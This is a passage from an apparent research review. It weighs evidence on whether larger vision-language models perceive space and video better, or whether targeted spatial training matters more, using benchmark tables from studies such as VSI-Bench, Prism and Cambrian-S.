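Three children aged six and seven averaged 95. The best model, GPT-5, scored 67, and the open models scored between 24 and 39.

| Family | Score by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 34.3 (4B), 38.6 (8B), 36.3 (30B, 3B active) |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.7 (4B), 30.3 (8B), 34.1 (14B), 33.8 (38B) |
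| LLaVA-NeXT | 23.8 (8B), 30.1 (72B), 29.8 (110B) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 29.4 (7B), 33.6 (72B) |

Wang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law Paradox" and stress that Qwen3-VL peaks at 8B. They suspect semantic interference, in which a more powerful language backbone applies too much reasoning to simple visual tasks and produces plausible answers that don't match the picture.

Among the three Qwen3-VL models, the 8B scores highest and also has the most active parameters, so the peak doesn't require such an explanation. The drop from 8B to 30B is also only 2.3 points, or about 12 of 500 questions, which chance could easily produce.

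If semantic interference were the cause, the drop should also be largest on tasks where knowledge contradicts the picture, like the five-legged cat. That task counts towards the scores for visual memory, which falls by 3.3 points, and visual discrimination, which falls by only 1.2. The largest drop, 4 points, is in recognising incomplete shapes, a score that doesn't include the cat task. Other evidence on overthinking is mixed. Qwen3-VL's reasoning versions score an average of 1.6 points lower than the ordinary ones on perception in *Visual Room 2.0*, as one would expect if overthinking hurts. But in the cases that Saxena and colleagues re-ran, step-by-step reasoning raised the larger models' accuracy by an average of 5.2 points and lowered the smaller models' by 3.9. If powerful backbones overthought pictures, reasoning should have hurt the larger models more.

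The nearly flat curves for the other families are better evidence. LLaVA-NeXT gains 6 points from 8B to 72B and nothing after that. But scores here are low, as they are on UrbanVideo-Bench, so a model may perceive more without getting more answers right. For example, a model that follows a line nine tenths of the way through a tangle gets no credit.

### Perceptual constancy improves with size

A study of a more basic visual ability points the other way. Perceptual constancy means seeing an object as the same when its appearance changes: a white wall stays white in shadow, a distant car is no smaller than a near one, and a round plate seen from the side is still round. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on 236 such items, using both pictures and videos. For the 151 models whose size they could establish or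 estimate, they fitted a line:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.477 + 0.120 \, \log_{10}(\text{parameters in billions})$$

On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in model size adds 12 points, from about 58% at 7B to 70% at 70B. Model size accounts for 28% of the variation between models. The relationship is strongest for size constancy (31%) and much weaker for shape constancy (11%) and colour constancy (10%).

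The fit mixes families, but the paper also lists every model's score, which allows comparisons within families:

| Family | Accuracy by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.2 (3B), 65.3 (7B), 87.7 (72B) |
| Qwen2-VL | 66.1 (2B), 69.9 (7B), 84.7 (72B) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 51.7 (0.5B), 68.6 (7B), 69.1 (72B) |
| InternVL2 | 45.3 (1B), 47.5 (2B), 65.7 (4B), 64.4 (8B), 64.8 (26B), 68.2 (40B), 66.9 (76B) |
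| InternVL2.5 | 55.5 (1B), 41.5 (2B), 57.6 (4B), 55.1 (8B), 66.5 (26B), 60.6 (38B), 75.4 (78B) |

Both Qwen families improve between 7B and 72B, by 22 and 15 points. InternVL2 levels off after 4B and LLaVA-OneVision after 7B, while InternVL2.5 improves unevenly. Sun and colleagues propose that size constancy improves steeply once a model passes 10 to 13 billion parameters, but InternVL2's jump, from 37.8 to 67.3, comes between 2B and 4B.

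General knowledge may explain some of this, as it may for object size on VSI-Bench, and it could be why size constancy depends most on model size. But it doesn't explain Qwen2.5-VL's gain on colour, where knowledge seems less useful. The colour score rises from 38 at 3B to 78 at 72B, with nearly all of the gain made by 7B.

### Inverse scaling on video

No one seems to have applied the paired count to video. The closest evidence comes from a few benchmark papers that also test several sizes of one model family, and their results disagree.

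The clearest statement of this view is in *RTV-Bench* (Xun, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which reports that larger models do not score significantly higher and sometimes score slightly lower. The benchmark uses 552 videos of driving, sport and first-person activity, and asks the same question at several moments as the right answer changes, such as what a person is holding. However, scores are low in general, and the 7B models that were not built for live video get between 33% and 40%, so KidVis's floor problem may apply here too.

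*TimeBlind* (2026), a test of how well models follow events and movement over time, reports that Qwen3-VL improves by only 6.1 points from 8B to 235B and remains 72.4 points below people. That comparison used one frame per second, but the models in a separate test of frame rates all did best at five, so missing frames may have lowered scores at every size.

Whether InternVL2 improves with size depends on which sizes are compared. In *Online Video Understanding* (2025), the 1B, 2B and 4B models score almost the same and the 8B model is clearly better. In *SVBench* (2025), which tests conversations about streaming video, scores improve with size up to 40B and then fall at 76B. *SVBench* reports a similar drop on another video benchmark and suggests that the 76B model's language backbone, which comes from the Llama 3 series, may be the cause. If it is, the drop is due to a change of backbone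 rather than to size.

Output format can also make a larger model look worse at perception than it is. *BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests 14 skills that a robot needs, some with pictures and some with video. InternVL3-14B scores 15 points lower than the 8B model at pointing to a named object in a picture (37.9 against 52.7), but only 2 points lower on a video task about which actions a person has already carried out. As on V-STAR, the coordinate format may explain the gap in pointing, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores just 6% on that task.

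A drop in accuracy at larger model sizes can disappear when the test changes. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested whether Qwen 3 language models could find a path through a puzzle. When the models wrote out the whole path, accuracy rose to 12.6% at 14B and then fell to 5.2% at 32B. When they chose one valid move at a time, so that formatting errors were impossible, the 32B model did best.

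The number of frames a model sees can also distort comparisons between sizes. *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models of many sizes the latest 2, 4, 8 or 16 frames of a video. Many small and mid-sized models stopped improving, or got slightly worse, beyond 4 frames, while some of the larger ones benefited from more. A comparison at 4 frames may therefore understate what a large model can do, and one at 16 may exaggerate its lead. The best number of frames also differed between the two families, so no single number is fair to every model.

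In contrast, *From Indoor to Open World* (2025) reports that larger models in the QwenVL and InternVL families do better on both VSI-Bench and a benchmark that shows indoor scenes from several viewpoints. BLINK's multi-view questions also show several views of one scene, so the gains on the second benchmark mean that larger models don't have a general weakness with multiple views.

Ordinary training could cause many of the bumps in scores across model sizes. *Temporal Gains, Spatial Costs* (2026) fine-tuned models on video and then tested them on still images. Between 3B and 32B, the effect on image scores varied by benchmark with no steady trend, while the 72B model did about as well as before or slightly better. The same training step can therefore weaken perception at one size but not another, and comparing only the finished models would show a dip that looks like an effect of size.

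## The case that training matters more than size

The third view is that what models see during training matters more than their size. Captions on the web name the things in a picture but rarely say how far apart they are or where the camera stood. A model of any size could therefore recognise a kettle but have had little practice at judging its distance. Brown, Ray and colleagues note in *SIMS-V* (2025) that many researchers blame this gap for the weak spatial skills of current models. If they are right, a small model with the right training should beat a much larger one without it, and models of different sizes should score about the same once they have all had that training. Results on VSI-Bench support the first prediction strongly and the second less strongly.

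### How software writes the training questions

Software writes most of the training questions, much as it did for VSI-Bench. *OpenSpatial* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in detail. The process starts from a 3D scan in which every object has a box described by nine numbers, three each for centre, dimensions and rotation. Software projects each box into each video frame and drops any box that falls outside the picture. It then uses the depth of the pixels to check whether something else hides the object. This produces a list of the objects visible in each frame, which templates turn into questions.

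In one question from the training set of *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, a person stands by the stove facing the electrical outlet, and the model must say where the faucet is from there. The answer is "right-back", which software can calculate from the centres of the three objects' bounding boxes. Suppose that, seen from above, the stove is at (0, 0), the outlet at (0, 2) and the faucet at (1.5, −1), in metres. The person looks along the second axis, so the faucet is 1.5 metres to the right and 1 metre behind. The training set excludes questions whose answer is too close to the border between two directions, and questions that name an object that appears more than once in the room.

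Checking the training questions matters a lot. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200,000 questions, its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.0 to 41.7. Without the filter that removes questions about hidden objects, training lowered the score to 32.1, presumably because the model learned to make up answers about things the frames don't show.

Labelled scans are scarce, so some teams use simulators. Brown and colleagues generate homes with three to eight rooms and send a virtual camera to the centre of each room, where it turns a full circle. The simulator stores the position of every object, including those out of view, so the answers contain no measurement errors. Other teams start from ordinary web videos. One network labels the objects, another outlines them, and software estimates their 3D boxes.

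### Small models after spatial training

Four teams published results of such training in November 2025. *Visual Spatial Tuning* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 4.1 million samples covering 19 skills, such as ranking objects by depth, drawing 3D boxes and working out how the camera moved between two pictures. Nearly two thirds of the samples are single images and only 2.1% are videos. *Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 590,000 questions from ten sources. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* used SenseNova-SI, a set of about eight million samples, and *SIMS-V* used only 25,000 samples.

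| Model | Spatial training data | VSI-Bench before | VSI-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Visual Spatial Tuning, 4.1 million | 29.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Visual Spatial Tuning, 4.1 million | 38.9 | 60.6 |
| Cambrian-S 7B | 590,000, plus general video data | 35.7 | 65.1 |
| InternVL3-2B | SenseNova-SI, 8 million | 33.0 | 63.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | SenseNova-SI, 8 million | 42.1 | 68.8 |
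| Qwen3-VL-8B | SenseNova-SI, 8 million | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | SIMS-V, 25,000 | 36.0 | 44.4 |

(The Cambrian-S row comes from a comparison of training recipes. The released model scores 67.5.)

Several of these small models beat much larger ones that had no such training. LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on 25,000 simulated examples, scored 44.4, against 41.2 for the 72B model in the same family. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 57.9, while the untuned 32B model scored 40.9. InternVL3-2B reached 63.7, while the untuned InternVL3-38B scored 48.9 in the tests reported in *Visual Spatial Tuning*. Differences between test set-ups might account for a few points of that last gap, but not all 15. On this benchmark, size evidently can't make up for missing training. These comparisons don't show that size is useless, however, because the large models didn't receive the training that the small ones did.

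Newer general models already include some of this training. In the tests of *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, the untuned Qwen3-VL-2B scores 50.4, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 32.3 with more than three times as many parameters. Further training therefore adds less to the newer models. The same eight million samples raised InternVL3-8B's score by 27 points but Qwen3-VL-8B's by only 7. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), training on 50,000 spatial examples raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average on ten spatial benchmarks from 61.0 to 65.1.

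When training on spatial questions improves a model's spatial perception, most of the gain comes from the spatial content and not from extra training in general. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tests this on three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training on 682 spatial questions raised their scores for spatial relations in still images by 12.9, 24.9 and 2.1 points, while training on 1,314 questions about other things changed them by +1.9, +5.4 and −2.0.

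But 682 questions seem far too few to teach a model to see where things are. More likely, the models already extracted much of this information and learned to use it in their answers. The results in *SIMS-V* also fit this explanation. The first 5,000 examples raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score from 36.0 to 42.5, and the next 20,000 added only 1.9 points. If so, some of the improvement comes from making better use of what the models already perceived rather than from better perception, though either would be useful in a robot.

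### How much data, and what kind

The eight-million-sample project, which trained InternVL3-8B on increasing amounts of data, provides the most complete curve of score against data. MMSI-Bench has hand-written questions about several images, MindCube has questions about parts of a scene that are hidden in the few views given, and SITE combines more than thirty datasets.

| Millions of samples | VSI-Bench | MMSI-Bench | MindCube | SITE |
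|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1 | 28.0 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 36.0 | 58.8 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 60.3 | 39.6 | 76.2 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 64.4 | 41.9 | 81.1 | 46.7 |
| 5 | 65.9 | 40.8 | 81.7 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 68.7 | 43.3 | 85.6 | 47.7 |

On VSI-Bench, the first million training samples add 14 points, the next two million add 8, and the last five million add 4. Scores on SITE level off after two million samples, and scores on MMSI-Bench nearly do after three million. The team doubts that more data alone will bring models up to human level. *OpenSpatial* reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-VL, whose VSI-Bench score rises from 36.0 to 51.8 with a fifth of the data and to 56.7 with all of it.

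The mix of training data seems to matter as much as the amount. In a separate run, training on 800,000 samples, a tenth of the full SenseNova-SI data, brought InternVL3-8B to 60.9. That is higher than the score after the first million samples on the curve and about the same as the score after two million.

Liu and colleagues show how much the choice of data can change the result. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on four rival datasets with the same recipe. The first row gives the 7B model's scores before this training.

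| Training data | VSI-Bench | BLINK |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 55.3 |
| Cambrian-S, 590,000 | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| SenseNova-SI, 800,000 | 55.0 | 59.7 |
| Visual Spatial Tuning, 500,000 | 44.6 | 61.4 |
| OpenSpatial, 500,000 | 43.0 | 64.2 |

The two columns rank the datasets in opposite orders. The data that help most on videos of rooms slightly lower the score on BLINK, the still-image test of perception. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* reports a larger drop. After training on the Cambrian-S questions alone, InternVL3-8B rose from 42.1 to 64.0 on VSI-Bench but fell from 41.5 to 26.7 on MindCube, where guessing scores 33. If the training had simply improved the model's perception, both scores should have risen.

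The main objection to the third view is that training may prepare models for the test without improving their perception. As with the fine-tuned models on VSI-Bench, familiar templates and similar rooms could raise a model's score. *Visual Spatial Tuning*, which added training data in stages, gives some reason to suspect this. Image data raised the 3B model's VSI-Bench score from 29.6 to 38.4, and adding general video data left it at 38.1. Adding spatial questions about videos, including counts and orders of appearance like those in VSI-Bench, then raised it to 54.7.

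Practice with the question format can't explain all of the gains, though some remain when models train without pictures and some shrink on corrected questions. Brown and colleagues compared a training mix that copied most of VSI-Bench's question types with one that had only three: absolute distance, relative direction and appearance order. The narrower mix did better at every amount of data they tried. The training rooms were simulated, so the model couldn't learn the typical dimensions of the test rooms from them. Practice on a question type can also lower its score, as when the model trained on 5,000 simulated counting questions and its score on counting with free answers dropped by 22 points.

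The limits are clearer on longer videos. In VSI-SUPER's recall task, a model has to remember where an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, appeared during a long tour of several homes. Cambrian-S-7B gets 38.3% right on 10-minute videos, 6.0% on 60-minute videos and 0% on longer ones. Its score for counting objects across many rooms is close to zero even at 10 minutes when it receives one frame per second. *Cambrian-S* concludes that data and model size are both necessary but not sufficient. Changing the method helped more. When the model counted objects in each stretch of video separately and software added up the results, its counting score was about 38 on 10-minute videos and 28 on two-hour ones.

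### What pretraining leaves in the features

The training a model receives before spatial training also matters. *Cambrian-S* trained four versions of one model on the same 590,000 spatial questions, and the versions differed only in their earlier training. The version that had only learned to connect images to its language model scored 57.2 on VSI-Bench. The version that had also trained on millions of general images and videos scored 69.2, a 12-point difference with no change in size.

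*Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of pretraining more directly. Vision-language models learn to connect pictures with words, while video-generation models learn to produce realistic video, which requires a room to keep its shape as the camera moves. The team froze ten vision-language models and eight video generators so that they could learn nothing new, then trained small networks, called probes, to read answers from each model's internal features for a video. One probe had to name the kinds of object in the video, another to group the pixels that belong to the same object across views, and a third to recover depth and camera movement.

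| Model | Naming objects | Grouping pixels | Depth error | Camera movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models, average | 92.1 | 22.7 | 0.113 | 0.330 |
| Video generators, average | 69.9 | 13.2 | 0.072 | 0.527 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 24.3 | 0.091 | 0.424 |
| WAN2.1 1.3B (generator) | 68.0 | 16.4 | 0.065 | 0.501 |
| Features of Qwen3-VL-8B and WAN2.1 14B together | 92.3 | 23.7 | 0.042 | 0.615 |

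(Higher is better except for depth error, where 0.1 means an error of about 10%.)

The vision-language models in the study are much better than the generators at objects but much worse at geometry. A generator with 1.3 billion parameters beats every vision-language model on depth and camera movement, including those with 8 billion. Among the vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-2B roughly matches InternVL3-8B on geometry, perhaps because of Qwen's 3D training. Both results support the view that training matters more than size.

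The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the generators processed 76 consecutive frames and the vision-language models received only 20 of them. The extra frames probably make camera movement easier to recover. The depths and camera positions used as ground truth also came from another neural network, not from measurements. Finally, a probe shows only that the information is in the features, not that the model uses it to answer questions.

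The same results also contain evidence that size matters. In all four vision-language families, camera movement becomes easier to recover as the models grow. In Qwen3-VL, the score rises from 0.371 at 2B to 0.390 at 4B and 0.424 at 8B. Object naming shows no such trend, and in Qwen3-VL it falls from 93.6 to 91.1, but these scores are so high that there was little room to improve.

### The same training data at several sizes

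The fairest test of the argument for size is to give models of several sizes the same spatial training and see whether the larger ones still perform better. Four projects have done this.

| Models and spatial training | VSI-Bench by size | BLINK by size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, none | 29.6 (3B), 38.9 (7B), 40.9 (32B) | 47.6, 56.4, 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Visual Spatial Tuning | 57.9 (3B), 60.6 (7B), 58.7 (32B) | 59.1, 62.1, 65.4 |
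| Qwen2.5-VL, OpenSpatial | 55.2 (3B), 56.7 (7B), 57.3 (32B) | 61.0, 65.9, 68.2 |
| InternVL3, none | 33.0 (2B), 42.1 (8B) | 50.8, 53.5 |
| InternVL3, SenseNova-SI | 63.7 (2B), 68.8 (8B) | 52.4, 63.9 |
| Cambrian-S | 50.6 (0.5B), 54.8 (1.5B), 57.3 (3B), 67.5 (7B) | not reported |

After spatial training, the larger model usually still scores higher, but the size of its lead depends on the benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL, spatial training shrinks the gap between the 3B and 32B models on VSI-Bench from 11 points to 1 or 2. On BLINK it only halves the gap, from 12 points to 6 or 7. *Visual Spatial Tuning* raises the 3B model's score on VSI-Bench by 28 points, far more than a tenfold increase in size does. On BLINK it adds 11.5 points, about the same as moving up to the 32B model without spatial training. So training clearly matters more than size on VSI-Bench, which the training questions resemble,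 and about as much as size on BLINK, which they resemble less.

With InternVL3, the gap between the 2B and 8B models on BLINK even grows, because training adds 10 points to the 8B model's score and less than 2 to the 2B model's. On MindCube, the 2B model stays at 41.8 while the 8B model reaches 85.7. The SenseNova-SI paper suggests that 2B parameters may be too few to learn changes of viewpoint reliably. But the 2B model's score on relative direction in VSI-Bench rose from 34.9 to 73.1, and that task also requires a change of viewpoint. Limited capacity can't explain both results without an account of how the two tasks differ.

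In the Cambrian-S family, the counting score rises only from 67.9 at 0.5B parameters to 73.2 at 7B, while the relative direction score rises from 46.5 to 76.2. With the same training, then, size helps much less on a task close to perception than on one that needs a lot of geometry.

Drawing 3D boxes around objects is also close to a pure perception task, and here the largest model does worst. On one standard test, the models from *Visual Spatial Tuning* score 26.5 at 3B, 28.0 at 7B and 22.5 at 32B. Yang and colleagues suggest that 7B may be enough for such a basic task. That would explain a plateau, but not why the 32B model scores below the 3B one. The way the largest model learned the task seems a more likely cause.

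The evidence that size helps is better in model families that have had no extra spatial training. Li and colleagues tested three such families on OVO-S-Bench, whose first-level questions are only about the current view. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on these questions rises steadily, by 11.8 points in Qwen3-VL, 13.9 in Qwen3.5 and 20.3 in InternVL3.5, or 5 to 9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This is some of the best evidence that larger models perceive more in video, because the questions require little beyond perception. Accuracy on planning and imagined changes improves less evenly, and Li and colleagues think the mix of training data matters as much as size there. On allocentric maps, even the best of these models stays about 39 points below people.

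Some of what looks like spatial skill may not need vision. *More Than Seeing* (2026) trains models of many sizes on the same amount of data and tests their spatial reasoning with text alone. Scores rise from 15.4 for the smallest model to 44.3 for the largest, and from 15.1 to 39.9 in matched runs without visual content. Larger models could therefore score higher on a spatial video benchmark partly because they reason better about what they see. More training also helps, since the largest model scored only 22.6 after a thirteenth of the data.

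Larger models may also be better at applying their training to new kinds of question. The Cambrian-S training data contain no route-planning questions, yet the 7B model scores 41.8 on that task. The three smaller models score between 25.8 and 29.9, about what they would get by always choosing the most common answer. A designer who knows exactly what a robot will have to judge can probably train a small model to do it, but a larger model looks safer if the robot may face kinds of question that its training data don't cover.

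## Is the limit in seeing, in reasoning or in the vision encoder?

Embodied-R did not test what happens when the model that reads the notes stays the same and the model that writes them changes size. Other researchers have since run that test with still images, and the three views predict different results. If larger models perceive better, a smaller note-writer should lower the score. If perception levels off, a smaller writer should lower the score only slightly until it is very small. If training matters more than size, the right training should recover most of what a small writer loses. Visual Room 2.0 tried to isolate perception by sorting its questions, but each model still had to see and answer in one step.

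### One model describes, another answers

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested perception separately from reasoning. A language model first reads the question without the picture and lists what to look for, such as the arrangement of the objects if the question is where the catcher stands relative to home plate. A vision-language model then describes the picture following that instruction, and a language model answers the question from the description alone. *Prism* used GPT-3.5 for this last step with every vision-language model, so any difference in score had to come from the descriptions. If GPT-3.5 declined to answer for lack of information, *Prism* counted that as a failure of perception.

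The test was MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen because answering them requires the image. The table shows each model's score when it answers the questions itself, alongside GPT-3.5's score when it answers from that model's descriptions.

| Describing model | Answers directly | GPT-3.5 answers from its description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 33.1 | 38.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 13B | 34.3 | 37.0 |
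| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 37.6 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 40.4 | 41.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 51.6 | 44.0 |

LLaVA-NeXT gains 14.0 points from 7B to 34B when it answers directly, but only 3.7 when it just describes the image. The 34B model also uses a different series of language model, so size may not explain all of either gain. Qiao and colleagues concluded that a larger language backbone mostly improves reasoning. The larger LLaVA-v1.5 model's descriptions were no better than the smaller one's. The team suggested that backbone size may not matter when the vision encoder works at low resolution, which makes sense because a language model can't describe detail it doesn't receive.

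The team also examined why the larger LLaVA-NeXT models described pictures better, and found that their descriptions were more detailed, better organised and closer to the instructions. Asked to describe a man's hair, the 7B model described a coach's shirt and trousers, while the 34B model described the hair. The 7B model may have perceived the hair correctly but failed to follow the instruction. So even the 3.7-point gain does not come purely from better perception.

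However, GPT-3.5 may have hidden some real differences. Qiao and colleagues trained two describers of their own, a 2B and a 7B, and paired each with two readers. The 2B and 7B scored 43.3 and 43.7 with GPT-3.5, and 42.0 and 45.9 with the stronger Llama-3-70B. The gap grew from 0.4 points to 3.9, presumably because GPT-3.5 couldn't use the extra detail in the 7B model's descriptions. A flat curve in this kind of test can therefore mean either that perception doesn't improve with size or that the reader is too weak to use the improvement.

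### Shrinking only the language model

Qiao and colleagues mostly tested released models, which differ in more than size. The four models that Endo and Yeung-Levy built, with Qwen3 backbones from 8B down to 0.6B, are better matched. They all start with the same SigLIP encoder and train on 574,000 examples with one picture, then 309,000 with several pictures mixed with 150,000 of the first kind. (Training adjusts the encoder as well, so the four encoders are identical at the start but not necessarily at the end.)

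Most scores fall modestly from the 8B model to the 0.6B model, including those for science knowledge and general questions about pictures. The large drops are on tasks that require little besides looking. The score for grounding, which means marking where a described object is in a picture, falls by 48%. The score on NIGHTS, where the model picks which of two pictures looks more like a third, falls by 38%. The 0.6B model therefore gets at most 62% on NIGHTS, compared with 50% for guessing.

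Across all the datasets, the drop is larger where the 8B model depends more on the picture, measured as the difference between its scores with and without the picture. Part of this trend is arithmetic, since worse vision can't lower a model's score much if it does nearly as well without the picture. The small drop on knowledge questions is more informative, because a 0.6B language model knows far less than an 8B one.

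ImageNet, where the task is to name the main object in a photograph, is an exception to the pattern. The task is impossible without the image, yet the 0.6B model does very well. Endo and Yeung-Levy note that the task is visually simple and makes up a large share of the training data. A very small backbone can evidently learn a purely visual skill with enough training examples, which fits the third view better than the first.

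These results don't separate seeing from reasoning, so the two researchers applied Prism's method to their own models. They had Qwen3-8B write all the instructions in advance so that every describer received the same ones. They then shrank the describer and the reader separately.

Shrinking only the describer from 8B to 0.6B lowered accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points on tasks the models had trained on and by 7 points on MMStar, which they had not trained on. Shrinking the reader instead lowered accuracy by about as much. Even on MMStar's logical reasoning questions, shrinking the describer lowered accuracy at least as much as shrinking the reader. The exception was mathematics, where the describer's size hardly mattered. This part of the study left out grounding and ImageNet because they involve no reasoning, so the averages don't include the task with the largest drop.

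The pattern also holds in other developers' models. With the reader fixed, shrinking the describer lowers the MMStar score by 4.3 points in InternVL2.5 (8B to 2B) and by 5.3 points in Gemma 3 (12B to 4B). In each comparison, both sizes use the same vision encoder, so the size of the language backbone matters for perception as this method measures it.

### Why small backbones see less, and a partial remedy

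Endo and Yeung-Levy think the problem is the variety of skills that ordinary training on visual questions requires a model to learn, such as reading a sign, comparing two textures and finding the third person from the left. They draw on a theory that a model learns skills in discrete chunks and that its size limits how many it can learn. A small backbone would then lack some visual skills altogether. *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that seeing and reasoning use the same weights, so shrinking the language model reduces the capacity for both. It proposes that separate vision modules do all the seeing and that software convert their output into text for the language model, which never receives an image.

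If variety is the problem, one uniform visual skill should be easier for a small model to learn. Endo and Yeung-Levy first trained their describers on 950,000 general captions, which reduced the performance lost by shrinking them. They then added visual extraction tuning. They turned each training question and its answer into a statement, such as "the snow is white", and had Qwen3-VL-8B write a detailed description of the picture that included this fact. The small model then learned to produce that description when told to pay attention to the colour of the snow. Its task is therefore the same for every question, which is to describe what is relevant to it.

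With an 8B reader, the 382,000 extra examples had these effects:

| Describer | Trained tasks, captions only | Trained tasks, with extraction | MMStar, captions only | MMStar, with extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 77.6 | 82.8 | 40.4 | 44.0 |
| 1.7B | 80.3 | 84.4 | 44.4 | 49.0 |

Both describers improve by 4 to 5 points in most columns. The gap between them should shrink if the hypothesis is right, but it shrinks only on trained tasks, from 2.7 points to 1.6, and grows on MMStar, from 4.0 to 5.0. So the remedy works, but not clearly for the reason given. A simpler explanation is that the small models learned from the descriptions of a much stronger model, which had been given the right answers.

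The full system, Extract+Think, also lets the reader reason step by step. The table compares it with other small systems and with the largest system from Qiao and colleagues.

| System | Language models | Visual training examples | Trained tasks | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B | 8.8 million | 71.1 | 39.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.5B | 64 million | 83.2 | 48.2 |
| PrismCaptioner | 7B describes, 70B answers | 1.9 million | 78.3 | 45.7 |
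| Extract+Think | 0.6B describes, 1.7B answers | 2.4 million | 80.3 | 46.6 |
| Extract+Think | 1.7B describes, 4B answers | 2.4 million | 85.3 | 52.6 |

("Trained tasks" means the six that Endo and Yeung-Levy trained on. The other systems had different training data.)

A 0.6B describer with a 1.7B reader beats a pair more than thirty times its size, which strongly supports the view that training can outweigh size. The second row also supports it. InternVL2.5 has a 0.5B backbone and answers directly, yet it beats the smaller Extract+Think pair after training on about 27 times as many examples. Answering directly also saves a robot the time it would take to write out a description first.

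### How far the two studies really disagree

Two studies found similar changes in perception on MMStar, the benchmark they share, but they describe the effect of language model size differently. Qiao and colleagues report that perception stays fairly constant as the language model grows. On MMStar, LLaVA-NeXT gains 3.7 points when its backbone grows 4.9-fold, from 7B to 34B. Endo and Yeung-Levy report a severe loss as the language model shrinks. On MMStar, their describers lose 3.3 points when the model shrinks 4.7-fold, from 8B to 1.7B. Qiao and colleagues call their change slight partly because direct answers improved much more.

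The rest of the disagreement comes from what each team tested. Roughly half of Endo and Yeung-Levy's loss on MMStar occurs below 1.7B, at sizes that Qiao and colleagues didn't test. The 15-point loss is on tasks the models had trained on, and *Prism* has no equivalent. Qiao and colleagues also trained their own describers on captions, and Endo and Yeung-Levy found that this kind of training reduces the loss from shrinking the model. Someone choosing between an 8B and a 2B model should expect a moderate loss in what the model can report about a picture, and a larger loss below 2B.

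Both studies can measure only what a model writes down. Endo and Yeung-Levy give two examples of descriptions that led the reader to a wrong answer. For a picture of three guitarists, the description mentions two guitarists and a musician "playing an instrument", so the reader answers two. For another picture, the description lists the basketball players' shoes without making clear which player is closest to the camera, and the reader picks the wrong pair. The describer may have seen the third guitar and the order of the players without mentioning them.

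The effect varies widely between tasks. When the 0.6B model answers questions about book covers directly, it scores 41.1. When a 4B reader answers from the 0.6B model's descriptions, the score is 71.8, so the smaller model must have read far more of the text than its own answers suggested. On questions about text in everyday photographs, the 0.6B model scores higher directly (71.3) than through descriptions (50.7), so neither method reliably measures what it sees.

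Video makes the problem worse, since positions and movements are hard to put into words. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on VSI-Bench. GPT-4o scored 34.0 with the video, 29.3 with only captions written by LLaVA-Video-72B, and 14.5 with neither, so the captions provided about three quarters of the video's benefit. But LLaVA-Video-72B scores 40.9 when it answers the questions itself, which suggests that its captions leave out much of what it can use. No one seems to have repeated the shrinking experiment on video, where a small backbone also has to connect the frames.

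### What 163 wrong answers reveal

Yang and colleagues looked for the limit in a different way, by reading a model's explanations of its mistakes. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain, step by step, its answers to the 400 questions that people had also answered. Reviewers then examined 163 wrong answers, made up of every mistake on the multiple-choice tasks and the worse half of the answers on the numerical ones. They assigned each mistake to one or more of four types:

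- visual perception, when the model missed an object or took it for something else
- language, which includes faulty logic and arithmetic
- relational reasoning, when it got a distance, direction or size wrong
- a failed conversion between egocentric and allocentric views

If a mistake had two causes, the team counted each as half. The last two types, which the team groups as spatial reasoning, accounted for about 71% of the total. Yang and colleagues conclude that spatial reasoning is the main bottleneck.

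Some of these mistakes are clearly failures of reasoning. In one, the camera pans right from the edge of a bed to the window, and the model concludes that a person walking from the door to the bed must turn right to face the window. The correct turn is left. The model detected the pan but treated the camera's turn as the walker's.

But much of this result depends on how the errors were categorized. Only mistakes in naming objects count as perception errors, so a model that sees a chair and misjudges its distance has made a reasoning error by definition. If perception also includes positions and motion, an unknown share of the 71% classed as reasoning errors would count as perception errors. That share can't be determined from the model's explanations, because the model wrote them after answering and may have made up the figures in them.

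Another experiment in the same paper suggests that ordinary verbal reasoning is unlikely to be the limit. Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step lowered its average by about 4%, with the largest drops on object size and room size, though the same instruction helped on a general video test. Plan-Bench found that newer models do gain from written reasoning on spatial questions, so the drop may be due more to Gemini 1.5 Pro than to the task.

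### Maps drawn by the model, and true ones

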